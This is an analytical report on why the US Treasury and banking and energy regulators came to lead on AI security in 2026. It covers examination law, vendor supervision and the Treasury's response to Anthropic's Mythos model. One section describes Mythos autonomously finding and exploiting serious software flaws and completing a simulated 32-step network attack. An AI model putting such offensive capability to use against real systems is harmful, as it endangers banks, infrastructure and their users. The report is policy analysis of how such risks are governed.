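# Why finance ministries and sectoral regulators end up governing AI security

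## Before 2023: how financial and energy regulators came to examine technology

AI security means protecting people, firms and infrastructure from harm done with or by advanced AI systems, above all cyberattacks, and protecting the systems themselves. In 2026 governments gave much of this work to finance ministries, banking supervisors and energy regulators, which had existed for decades. This report explains why governments chose them and what they can legally do.

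Most of what financial and energy regulators can now do about AI at a bank or a power company still rests on laws that mention neither "AI" nor "Super Intelligence". A US order of September 2026 made the latter the federal government's official term for AI. These laws cover account books, external computer centres and high-voltage lines, and the oldest date from the American Civil War.

### Ministries, central banks and supervisors

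A finance ministry, such as the US Treasury or the UK's HM Treasury, manages public money and financial policy. A central bank issues the currency, sets interest rates and lends to banks in a crisis. A banking supervisor inspects how individual banks operate and can require changes. It is one kind of sectoral regulator, a body that oversees a single industry, including the technology that industry uses. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England are both central banks and banking supervisors.

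The United States divides banking supervision by type of charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises most of the rest. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which take deposits and are owned by their members. Since 1979 these agencies have coordinated their methods through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC).

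The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau within the Treasury, examines banks rather than the department itself doing so. Under the U.S. Code section *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, the Comptroller appoints the examiners "with the approval of the Secretary of the Treasury". A separate provision of federal banking law bars the secretary from holding up the Comptroller's rules or intervening in the Comptroller's cases unless another law specifically allows it. A secretary worried about a large bank's defences can therefore call its chief executive or ask the Comptroller to look into them, but cannot run the examination or decide its outcome.

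### How a bank examination works

Examination authority is the legal power to enter a firm, see its records, question its staff and require it to correct faults. For national banks, the U.S. Code lets an examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC's handbook for its examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), describes this as prompt and unrestricted access to directors, employees and documents of any type. An examiner needs no warrant or suspicion of wrongdoing. Bank examinations take place on a regular schedule, whereas most regulators of business step in after something has gone wrong.

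The OCC must examine each bank it supervises at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank has less than $3 billion in assets, is well capitalised and well rated, is under no formal enforcement order and has not changed control in the past year. It may examine a bank more often, and its teams work at the largest banks full time, all year.

Before a visit, the examiner in charge sets the scope and sends the bank a letter requesting the material the team wants to see. The team reads the bank's response, divides up the work and holds an entrance meeting with management. Examiners then assess the bank's condition, sample its transactions and check whether its controls and audits work as management believes, investigating further where the first answers leave doubt. At small banks, generalist examiners usually carry out the technology review as well, while specialists do it at larger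 and more complicated banks, according to the OCC.

Examiners then assign ratings from 1 (best) to 5. The main rating, CAMELS, is named for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Technology is rated separately under FFIEC's *Uniform Rating System for Information Technology*, which has four components: audit, management, development and acquisition, and support and delivery. The agencies use this system for both banks and the companies that supply them.

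Examiners record a fault that the bank must correct as a "matter requiring attention" in their report. The label dates back to at least 1951, when instructions to national bank examiners treated that page as among the most important in the report. Management responds with a plan that gives causes, dates and the names of those responsible, and examiners return to check that the repair works. If it does not, or if the fault was serious from the start, the agency can take enforcement action. Congress let the agency use its strongest tools when it finds an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase Congress never defined, and most of these tools are also available for a breach of law. They range from cease-and-desist orders and daily fines to the FDIC's termination of a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

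In August 2026 two of the agencies narrowed the grounds for this kind of supervisory action. Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The bar for a matter requiring attention is a little lower, because examiners can issue one if such harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has actually violated banking law. Anything less becomes a "supervisory observation", which leaves the bank to decide what to do, according to the OCC's bulletin *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The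 rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not sign the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Under the change, whether a cybersecurity weakness at a bank counts as unsafe or unsound depends only on how severe and how likely the financial harm is, after credit for other controls that might contain it. The OCC and FDIC cite unsupported operating systems and poor patching (installing security fixes) as weaknesses that other controls may not readily offset. Several commenters on the draft objected that a likelihood test would keep examiners from acting on improbable but very large dangers. The agencies answered that the lower bar would have been enough to catch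 Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, because the rise in interest rates was foreseeable in 2022. That answer is fair for interest rates, since an examiner can calculate the loss a given rise would cause, but it is much less convincing for a new kind of cyberattack, for which nobody has a comparable calculation.

### Following the work to outside suppliers

In 1962 Congress passed what is now the Bank Service Company Act to keep banks from escaping supervision by outsourcing work such as bookkeeping. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, banks at first could not hand work to an outside firm unless both sides assured the supervisor that it could examine that work. In 1978 Congress replaced the assurances with a requirement that the bank notify its supervisor within 30 days of signing the contract or of the start of the service, whichever comes first.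 The supervisor may then regulate and examine the work as if the bank were doing it itself on its own premises.

This service-provider authority applies to a company when it performs services for a regulated bank under contract, regardless of the company's size or importance. It extends only to the kinds of services the Act covers, which are mostly clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work.

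The Federal Regulatory Agencies' *Implementation of Interagency Programs for the Supervision of Technology Service Providers* (2012) describes how examiners use the power. They learn of new suppliers from bank notices, examinations, the press or the suppliers' own marketing. If they are unsure whether the Act applies, they obtain a contract and ask their lawyers. They can then make an exploratory visit, called a "discovery review", to determine whether the company falls outside the Act, poses so little risk that it can wait, or belongs in the regular programme. They examine companies in the programme every 24, 36 or 48 months, depending on each company's risk ranking. The largest companies, which run essential systems for many banks under different supervisors, go into a national programme that the agencies take turns leading.

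From there the steps resemble a bank examination. The request letter goes out at least four weeks ahead. The lead examiner has 45 days after the closing meeting to finish a draft report, and the supervisory office then has another 15 days to approve it. A technology rating of 3 or worse can lead to enforcement if all the participating agencies agree. Banks that use the supplier automatically receive the open part of the report if the rating is 4 or 5, and can generally get it on request otherwise. A bank that is still deciding whether to sign with the supplier cannot get it. The agencies may not charge the supplier for any of this. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still describes the guidelines as the method in use.

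### Regulators without the power

The three main banking agencies have this authority, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a version of it for consumer protection. The credit union regulator, the NCUA, has no independent authority over technology suppliers, according to a footnote in the Federal Regulatory Agencies' guidelines. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also lacks it. The council of senior US financial regulators has repeatedly asked Congress to give it to both agencies.

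In 1998 Congress feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and temporarily gave the NCUA the power to examine credit unions' technology vendors. That power was still in force when the federal banking agencies (1999) and the NCUA signed an agreement with First Data, a large processor of card payments, over a system called Envoy. First Data had to finish testing by 30 June 1999 and put a repaired system into service by 11 July. If it missed the second date, it had to warn every affected bank and credit union in writing and let any that asked leave their contracts without a termination fee. It could not sign up new financial institutions for the system until it was ready. Those were strong terms for a company that was not a bank, but First Data consented to them and gave up its right to challenge the agreement, so no court tested how far the agencies could have gone without its consent.

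Congress let the NCUA's power lapse at the end of 2001. A 2011 case illustrates the difference. After a security breach at the payments processor FIS, the FDIC wrote directly to the company about its security practices, while the NCUA advised credit unions to reconsider their dealings with FIS, according to CU Times' *Jack Henry Hit With OCC Enforcement Order* (2014).

### One supplier, from flood to release

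The subject of that article, Jack Henry & Associates of Monett, Missouri, sells the core software that thousands of small banks and credit unions use to keep their accounts. It also ran a centre in Lyndhurst, New Jersey, that processed cheque images for banks. Hurricane Sandy flooded the building at the end of October 2012, the same month the guidelines on supplier examinations came out. The company moved the work to Oklahoma City and reported that the failure had affected more than 100 of its 1,300 core bank clients (Jack Henry, 2012).

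A hundred banks had lost a service on the same day for the same reason, and an examiner inside any one of them could have done little about it, so the agencies went to the supplier. They sent it a supervisory letter in December 2012 and a report of examination in February 2013, both unpublished, which found deficiencies in its disaster planning. The company then signed a formal agreement with the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. According to CU Times, the regulators stated in the agreement that they had identified "unsafe and unsound practices" in the company's disaster recovery. The agreement's official date is 4 December 2013, though CU Times gave the signing date as 13 November.

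The agreement required Jack Henry to assess and rank all its business functions and systems, fix its recovery plans across the company, and report regularly on progress. By then it had already spent $13.7 million on the effects of the storm, replaced the managers in charge of processing and brought in outside experts. In its *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, Jack Henry noted that there were no fines and called the agreement the lowest possible level of official action. That description understates the agreement's severity, because regulators also use informal agreements, which rank lower and which they do not publish.

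The regulators released Jack Henry from the agreement on 29 March 2016, three years and five months after the flood. The OCC's *Termination of the Agreement* (2016), a two-page notice, gives no detail of what had improved. It lists credit unions among the clients the agreement was meant to protect, but the NCUA, unlike in 1999, is not among the parties. The NCUA's lack of authority would explain its absence, as might the statement by Jack Henry's chief executive that the failure had affected no credit unions.

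Agencies can also take harsher action. In January 2014 the OCC published a cease-and-desist order that it and the FDIC had entered with two affiliated payment technology suppliers. According to Orrick's *OCC, FDIC Enforcement Action Targets Vendors’ Risk Management* (2014), the order's grounds included the lack of an internal auditor, workable disaster plans and procedures to identify software vulnerabilities. So by 2014 American bank regulators were already ordering software companies to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. It is less clear how the rule of August 2026 affects such cases, because it covers banks, savings associations and industrial loan companies but does not list technology suppliers.

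### Models as a source of risk

Supplier examinations check whether a system works and stays safe. Banks also rely on calculations, such as credit scores, loss forecasts and prices for complicated securities, that can be wrong even when the system runs perfectly. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on these calculations, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017 for banks with more than $1 billion in assets.

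SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the harm that follows when people act on output that is wrong, or that is right but unsuited to their purpose. For example, a lender that applies a good model of Ohio house prices to Florida can suffer heavy losses. The guidance's central remedy is "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who understand the model, have no stake in its success and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

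Validation has three parts. Someone independent of the model's builders examines whether its design makes sense and what evidence supports it. The bank then monitors the model in use, since markets and customers change. It also compares the model's forecasts with actual results, which is called back-testing.

The guidance also covered models that a bank bought. The bank was to ask the seller for evidence of how the product worked and where it failed, test it on the bank's own data, and know what it would do if the seller withdrew it. Because sellers often keep their code secret, the guidance advised banks in that position to rely more on testing the outputs. When banks took up machine learning, the guidance fitted it quite well, and it gave examiners a settled vocabulary for asking about software that no one at the bank had written. But it was guidance for banks and put no duty on the seller.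 It stood for fifteen years, until a 2026 revision that the OCC (2026) described as fitting the work to a bank's size and complexity.

### Treasury and the Department of Energy as coordinators

The Treasury's own role in cybersecurity comes from a separate line of policy. In 1998 a directive from President Clinton divided critical infrastructure into sectors and named a lead department for each, including the Treasury for banking and finance and the Department of Energy for electric power, oil and gas. Later presidents kept the arrangement, and a law that took effect on 1 January 2021 gave the departments their present title, sector risk management agency.

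Such an agency assesses the dangers to its sector, passes on warnings about threats, works with the companies' own security bodies and helps during incidents. The role carries no general power to give orders. It did give the Treasury a reason to know the security chiefs of the large banks, and it made the Treasury chair of a standing committee where federal and state financial regulators discuss threats to the system. The Treasury can therefore bring the right people together quickly when a new threat appears, but it has to rely on the regulators among them for anything compulsory.

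The Department of Energy also has a narrow emergency power, separate from its coordinating role. Under a 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act, if the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order emergency measures, for up to 15 days at a time, to protect or restore the most important parts of the grid. The everyday rules for grid security come from neither this power nor the coordinating role.

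### The electricity scheme

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The reliability rules for the American grid were then voluntary and written by an industry association now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Congress made the rules binding in 2005 with section 215 of the Federal Power Act. NERC still writes the standards, but a public body, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), decides whether they become binding. This makes NERC close to what finance calls a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces an industry's rules under a government agency's supervision.

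A new standard starts as a formal request. A team of engineers and other specialists, mostly from the industry, writes a draft and publishes it for comment. A body of registered voters then votes on the draft. Utilities dominate this body, but it also includes large customers and state officials. The draft needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by group, which often takes several rounds. NERC's board then adopts the text and files it with FERC.

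FERC reviews whether a proposed standard is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest, and must by law give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. It can approve the standard, send it back, or direct NERC to produce one on a particular subject, but it cannot write or edit a standard itself. In January 2008 it approved the first mandatory set of cybersecurity standards and, in the same order, told NERC to improve many of them, because this was the quickest way to get mandatory rules in place.

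The procedure draws on people who run control rooms, who know which safeguards would trip the equipment they are meant to protect, and a utility will find it hard to call a rule unworkable when its own engineers helped write it. But the procedure is slow, and a majority of those who will bear the cost must agree. In July 2016, FERC directed NERC to write a standard on the risks from the hardware and software that utilities buy. FERC approved the standard in October 2018, and it became binding in October 2020.

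Enforcement is stricter than the drafting process. NERC and its regional bodies audit utilities and can penalize them after notice and a chance to be heard. NERC files the penalty with FERC, and it takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it. In 2005 Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. It withheld the utility's name for security reasons, but the press identified the company as Duke Energy.

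Section 215 covers the "bulk-power system", meaning the interconnected transmission network and the generation that keeps it stable. It does not apply to Alaska or Hawaii. Congress also expressly excluded local distribution facilities, the lower-voltage lines and substations that carry power from the transmission network to homes and businesses, because the states had regulated these for about a century and wanted to continue. A single utility may therefore run one control system under federal cybersecurity standards and another under its state commission's requirements, which in some states are minimal, even though an attack on either system could black out a city.

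### How far the powers reach

When FERC ordered the electricity standard on purchases, it deliberately placed obligations on the utilities that buy and none directly on sellers. It also has no equivalent of the Bank Service Company Act that would let it examine the work a supplier does for a utility. Banking regulators can examine a bank's suppliers, but only for work done under contract. Britain and the European Union have since given their financial regulators direct powers over critical technology suppliers.

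American examiners therefore begin with the bank that uses an AI model. They can ask why it chose the model, how it tested it and what it would do without it. If the bank buys directly from the developer that trained the model, and the agencies' lawyers decide that the Bank Service Company Act covers the service, examiners could look at how the developer performs it and could perhaps make demands as strict as those First Data accepted. If the bank gets the same model through a cloud company, the developer is a supplier's supplier, and the examiners' authority over it is much less certain. In either case, the Act does not let examiners decide how the developer trains its next model, whom else it sells to or whether it should release the model at all. And when a criminal uses a model to attack a bank that never bought it, examiners have no contract to trace back to the developer.

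## 2023 to May 2026: how the US Treasury came to lead on AI security

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was the broadest American attempt up to then to deal with the dangers of AI. It divided the work among existing departments instead of setting up a new regulator. The order gave agencies with authority over a critical sector 90 days to assess how the use of AI could expose that sector to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. It required the Department of Energy to develop tests of whether a model's output could add to nuclear, biological or energy-security threats, and the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies training the largest models. It only encouraged independent regulators, such as the Federal Reserve, to use their powers, because presidents had by custom not given orders to such bodies.

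The Treasury's task was to publish a report within 150 days on how financial firms should manage the cybersecurity risks specific to AI. Its staff interviewed 42 companies and reported in March 2024 that large banks were building their own AI defences, while small ones lacked the data and expertise to do the same. The report was only advisory, but through it the Treasury and the banks began discussing AI and security two years before the subject became urgent.

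President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He notified Congress that March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation ended the instructions to the agencies but did not change the banking and energy laws or the departments' roles as coordinators for their sectors, which did not depend on Biden's order.

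In 2023 it seemed possible that Congress would create a dedicated AI regulator instead. In May of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, which existing regulators could enforce. In September the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a plan for an independent licensing body, but Congress never enacted it. In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, left AI legislation to the existing committees and stressed enforcing existing law. By September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley had turned to a bill to have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. As a result, no federal agency regulated AI developers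 as an industry in spring 2026.

### Mythos and the meeting of 7 April

On 7 April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), but decided not to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them without human guidance. One flaw, in an operating system that many firewalls run on, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and a single bank, JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them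 to repair their systems before models of similar ability became common.

British government testers confirmed that the model was an advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The institute estimated that the same attack would take a person 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would get into a well-defended one.

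Also on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, whose bank already had Mythos, could not attend. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Neither Bloomberg nor the Reuters account in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported any binding order to the banks.

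The timing was partly luck. Many of the chief executives were in Washington that day for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks, and Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury", as the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett put it. The department already had its own AI round table on 7 April for banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators. According to the Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026), the participants talked mainly about productivity, new products and keeping regulation flexible. They mentioned cyber threats as another subject on which firms might use AI to share information.

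Three days later, a Treasury spokesperson described the bank meeting as the start of a coordinated approach and promised more such meetings. According to the same statement, reported in PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*, the White House led the government's core task force on the subject and the Treasury was a member. So at this stage the Treasury led the work with banks but had no formal lead on anything wider.

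### The warnings about payments

Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks' warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment rails, the systems that carry money between banks, helped draw Bessent into AI policy. The banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money, and advanced models had made that fear worse. The most important of these systems, Fedwire, moves more than $4 trillion on an average day.

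An outage of this kind can begin outside the central bank. In one earlier cyberattack, which lasted several days, a technology company that some banks relied on for core services took its computers offline to limit the damage. Banks that reached Fedwire through that company had to use slower, manual ways of paying. Banks with no connection to it could still send payments as usual, but some received less money than they expected and had to use their reserves or borrow.

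Unlike the theft of a customer file, which harms one bank and its customers, a missed payment leaves the next bank short of money, and that bank may then miss payments of its own. The central bank usually responds by lending to the banks that are short and keeping the payment system open late, so there was a practical reason to include Powell, apart from his standing. Some of Bloomberg's sources also took his presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

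### Bessent, Cairncross and the postponed order

In that quarrel, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". On 17 April Bessent joined a meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the question of how other departments could work with Mythos. The Treasury was among the agencies that wanted access to the model for themselves.

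Formally, AI security fell to the National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate policy on cyber threats that cut across departments. Sean Cairncross had held the post since August 2025. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), citing anonymous officials and others familiar with the dispute, reports that he and Bessent disagreed from early on about who was responsible for what, and that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly on the risks to infrastructure and the financial system. Cairncross came to believe that the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A White House spokesperson told Axios that the two were working closely together.

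It is hard to judge from outside who was right about the pace, but Cairncross's office was active. From late April it held meetings with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about the wording of an executive order, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The office's lawyers had the participants sign non-disclosure agreements. According to the same article, the order bypassed the usual process in which departments comment on each other's drafts. That would have removed the normal way to settle a dispute about responsibilities.

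In a television interview on 3 May, Bessent warned that Americans should be concerned about AI-driven hacking of bank accounts and said the previous month had brought "a step change" in the power of one model (Penley, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*).

The draft order let developers choose whether to show the government their most capable models before release, and expressly ruled out any compulsory licence. It also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found it unclear why the Treasury, rather than an agency with cyber expertise, should run the clearinghouse, and suggested that Bessent's large role in the policy might be a reason.

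The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already on their way. David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning. Earlier in the week Sacks had indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing, according to Fortune (2026), but he told Trump on the call that it would work as a licensing regime in practice. The worry had some basis, since Hassett had publicly floated approving AI models in a similar way to medicines. Trump told reporters that he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reported that neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew of the cancellation beforehand. Several sources then expected Cairncross to lead the next steps,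 but within two weeks Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, that left the clearinghouse with the Treasury.

### Did legal power put the Treasury in front?

In April and May, Bessent relied on his ability to get important people into a room, which requires no statute. The Treasury itself does not examine banks. Bank regulators can inspect technology more closely than almost any other civilian body, but little of what happened in those months suggests that the government turned to finance for that reason. If examination authority had decided the matter, the Federal Reserve or the OCC would probably have led, and their examiners would probably have followed up with demands.

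Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, complained of much the same thing. In a letter to Bessent that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on 3 June, she wrote that he had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to Mythos, while the banking agencies pressed on with their proposal to limit examiners' grounds for action. She considered the proposal's likelihood test ill suited to flaws that nobody has yet exploited. Warren opposes the administration and wanted stricter supervision anyway, but she was right about the sequence of events, and Mythos did not stop the rule.

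A weaker version of the legal explanation is more plausible. A bank's chief executive is unlikely to ignore a warning from someone sitting beside the chair of the Federal Reserve, whose staff examine the bank. Bessent also had more influence over the regulators than banking law alone gave him. An executive order of February 2025 had placed independent agencies under closer White House control, and according to Warren, the Treasury then coordinated a common agenda for the financial regulators. But that agenda was to loosen supervision, so it is weak evidence that finance led because of its power to compel.

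None of this legal power gave the Treasury authority over Anthropic. When the government restricted the company's models in June, it used export controls, which the Department of Commerce administers.

### Contacts and staff

The Treasury already knew whom to contact about AI. It had opened its series of AI round tables on 4 March, a month before Mythos, with banks, insurers, technology firms and operators of financial markets attending, according to the Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026) of that session. It also had an AI office, and the council of senior financial regulators, which the treasury secretary chairs, had a working group on AI. By 7 April the department had announced cybersecurity as the theme of its next round table.

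The Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026) of that session, held on 27 April, illustrates how such contacts can be useful. Several firms reported that their suppliers were adopting AI tools without telling them. Others wanted clearer expectations about their suppliers' suppliers, over whom they had almost no control. Firms also asked for consistent rules on reporting cyber incidents, and suggested that regulators would hear about incidents sooner if reports did not lead to punishment. Firms may well find it easier to raise such concerns with a department that cannot penalise them, although regulators also attended this session.

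These contacts explain the speed of the first response better than they explain the Treasury's later influence. The round tables existed mainly to find "barriers to innovation", and their regular guests were financial firms. The Treasury had no comparable history with power companies or hospitals, and most of the government's technical knowledge of cyberattacks was outside the Treasury. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* places much of it in Cairncross's office and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which the June order only required the Treasury to consult. Even the bank meeting was possible partly because another organisation had brought the chief executives to Washington.

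### Would banks have suffered first?

Officials most often cited the danger to banks as the reason for the Treasury's lead. Fortune (2026) reported that Bessent led on Mythos "largely because of the threat" to the global financial system. When members of Congress asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, on 3 June why the Treasury was to run the clearinghouse, he answered that the biggest threats involving AI were "through financial gain", according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*. Figures in Warren's letter also support this reason. Financial firms had more data breaches in 2025 than any other industry, for the second year running, and nearly all the large ones depend on the same few cloud and security companies.

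Yet criminals can also extort money from hospitals and factories, which lack the security budget of a large bank. Bessent told senators that banks have "the strongest cybersecurity departments" of any industry, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The British tests indicated that the networks Mythos could certainly attack were small and weakly defended. Anthropic's published examples concerned software that every industry uses. Bloomberg noted that none was specific to financial institutions, though one browser flaw could have let a hostile website read data from a page belonging to the victim's bank.

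Banks differ from other institutions in how fast trouble spreads between them, as the payment warnings suggest. This is a good reason for a finance ministry to take charge of protecting payments, but a much weaker reason for it to take charge of handling software flaws in water systems.

### The gap where CISA had been

In earlier administrations, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have been the obvious candidate to lead on AI security. Congress founded it in 2018 to help protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. By spring 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff, had no permanent director and had never replaced its chief AI officer. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), a person familiar with Trump's thinking traced this to the 2020 election, which CISA's director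 at the time had called secure. An industry source told Axios that the agency was "at the table, not in the game". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April, CISA still had no access to Mythos two weeks after the model was announced, although the National Security Agency was using it and the Department of Commerce was reportedly testing it.

The cuts left a gap at CISA, and their timing fits the agency's lack of access. But it is not certain that the cuts explain the lack of access, since Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and some experts doubted that the agency had protected infrastructure well even at full strength. More importantly, the gap does not explain who would fill it. The administration had spent the previous year moving influence over cyber policy from CISA to the National Cyber Director, so Cairncross should have benefited.

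Cairncross's office was also weak. It had about 85 staff, and he told senators before his confirmation that he had no technical background in the field, though a former director of the office and other professionals supported him. Frazier, a legal scholar, points to a design flaw that predates Cairncross: Congress gave the director a broad mission but few powers that the president did not already have, so the job depends on the president's confidence in the director. Frazier also finds Cairncross's reported hesitation about the order hard to explain, because its information-sharing plans resembled what Cairncross had promised the Senate.

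### One minister's initiative

Bessent had that confidence, and for some time he had been taking on work outside a finance minister's usual business. In 2025 he became Trump's leading adviser on trade after the April tariff announcements upset the markets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bessent show*. Two weeks before Mythos, he was defending the war with Iran on television. A former Treasury official called this "weird" in Mueller's *Bessent plays point on Iran messaging* (2026). His move into AI fits this pattern. Axios reported that Wiles was receptive to his concerns about Mythos and the financial sector, and this helped reopen communication with Anthropic while the defence secretary was openly hostile to the company.

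In June, when Amazon's chief executive told White House officials about a weakness in the safeguards of an Anthropic model, they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Bessent, even though Bessent did not oversee the testing of AI models.

The main evidence against this explanation is that on 21 May a single telephone call from a former AI adviser set back Bessent's order. If Bessent's access to the president explained everything, he would at least have heard that the order was in trouble. Much of the reporting on his role also relies on anonymous officials, some of whom clearly sided with him in the dispute with Cairncross and had reason to present him as the one person who saw the danger in time.

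Canada offers a rough comparison. Its finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April to discuss cybersecurity, including Mythos. Canada had no equivalent of Bessent and no declining cyber agency like CISA, so a finance ministry can evidently get involved early without either. But the Canadians met a day after news of the Washington meeting came out, and may have been following its example. Exposure and existing contacts are probably enough to explain why finance officials were among the first to act, but not how a treasury secretary came to shape a policy on testing frontier models and repairing software across the economy. Bessent's own standing and the weakness of both cyber offices matter more there, and it is doubtful that either would have been enough alone. A strong CISA would have been difficult to push aside, and a treasury secretary less interested in the subject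 could have dealt only with the banks.

### What theories of task assignment predict

The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi observe in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that Congress often gives several agencies overlapping or connected powers over one problem. Congressional committees protect the agencies they oversee, compromises produce divided mandates, and each new law leaves most of the old ones in place. Merging the agencies afterwards is costly and rarely happens. Freeman and Rossi therefore discuss ways to coordinate them, including duties to consult, written agreements, joint rules and supervision by the White House.

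Their account predicts that the United States would spread AI security work over existing agencies, with instructions to consult each other, rather than create a new regulator. Executive Order 14110 did this in 2023, as did the draft of May 2026, under presidents who agreed on almost nothing else about AI. The theory doesn't explain which agency goes first. It also relies on the White House to coordinate, but the White House office that Congress had created for coordination was one of the two sides in this dispute.

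Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones address the question of who leads more directly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they call an institution with authority to decide an issue a "venue", and argue that the choice of venue depends on the issue's "image", the way people understand it. Their best-known case is nuclear power. While Americans saw it as cheap energy and progress, a friendly federal commission and a single congressional committee controlled it. Once critics had tied it to accidents and cost, courts, state regulators and rival committees took it up, and each new venue spread the new image further. People who lose in one venue therefore have a reason to look for another where their view of the issue will have more influence.

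In 2026, officials differed over what kind of problem Mythos was. The Pentagon treated it as a product from an unreliable supplier, Sacks saw any check on such models as a handicap in the race with China, and Bessent described the problem in terms of bank accounts. Where Bessent's description prevailed, the Treasury was the natural department to take the matter to. Sacks, who had attended the briefings on the order, took his own view to the president instead. One official accused Anthropic of similarly seeking a receptive audience, telling Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". The remark was hostile, and Anthropic had briefed several agencies before the release, but the company was fighting the Pentagon in court and had good reason to want an ally in another department.

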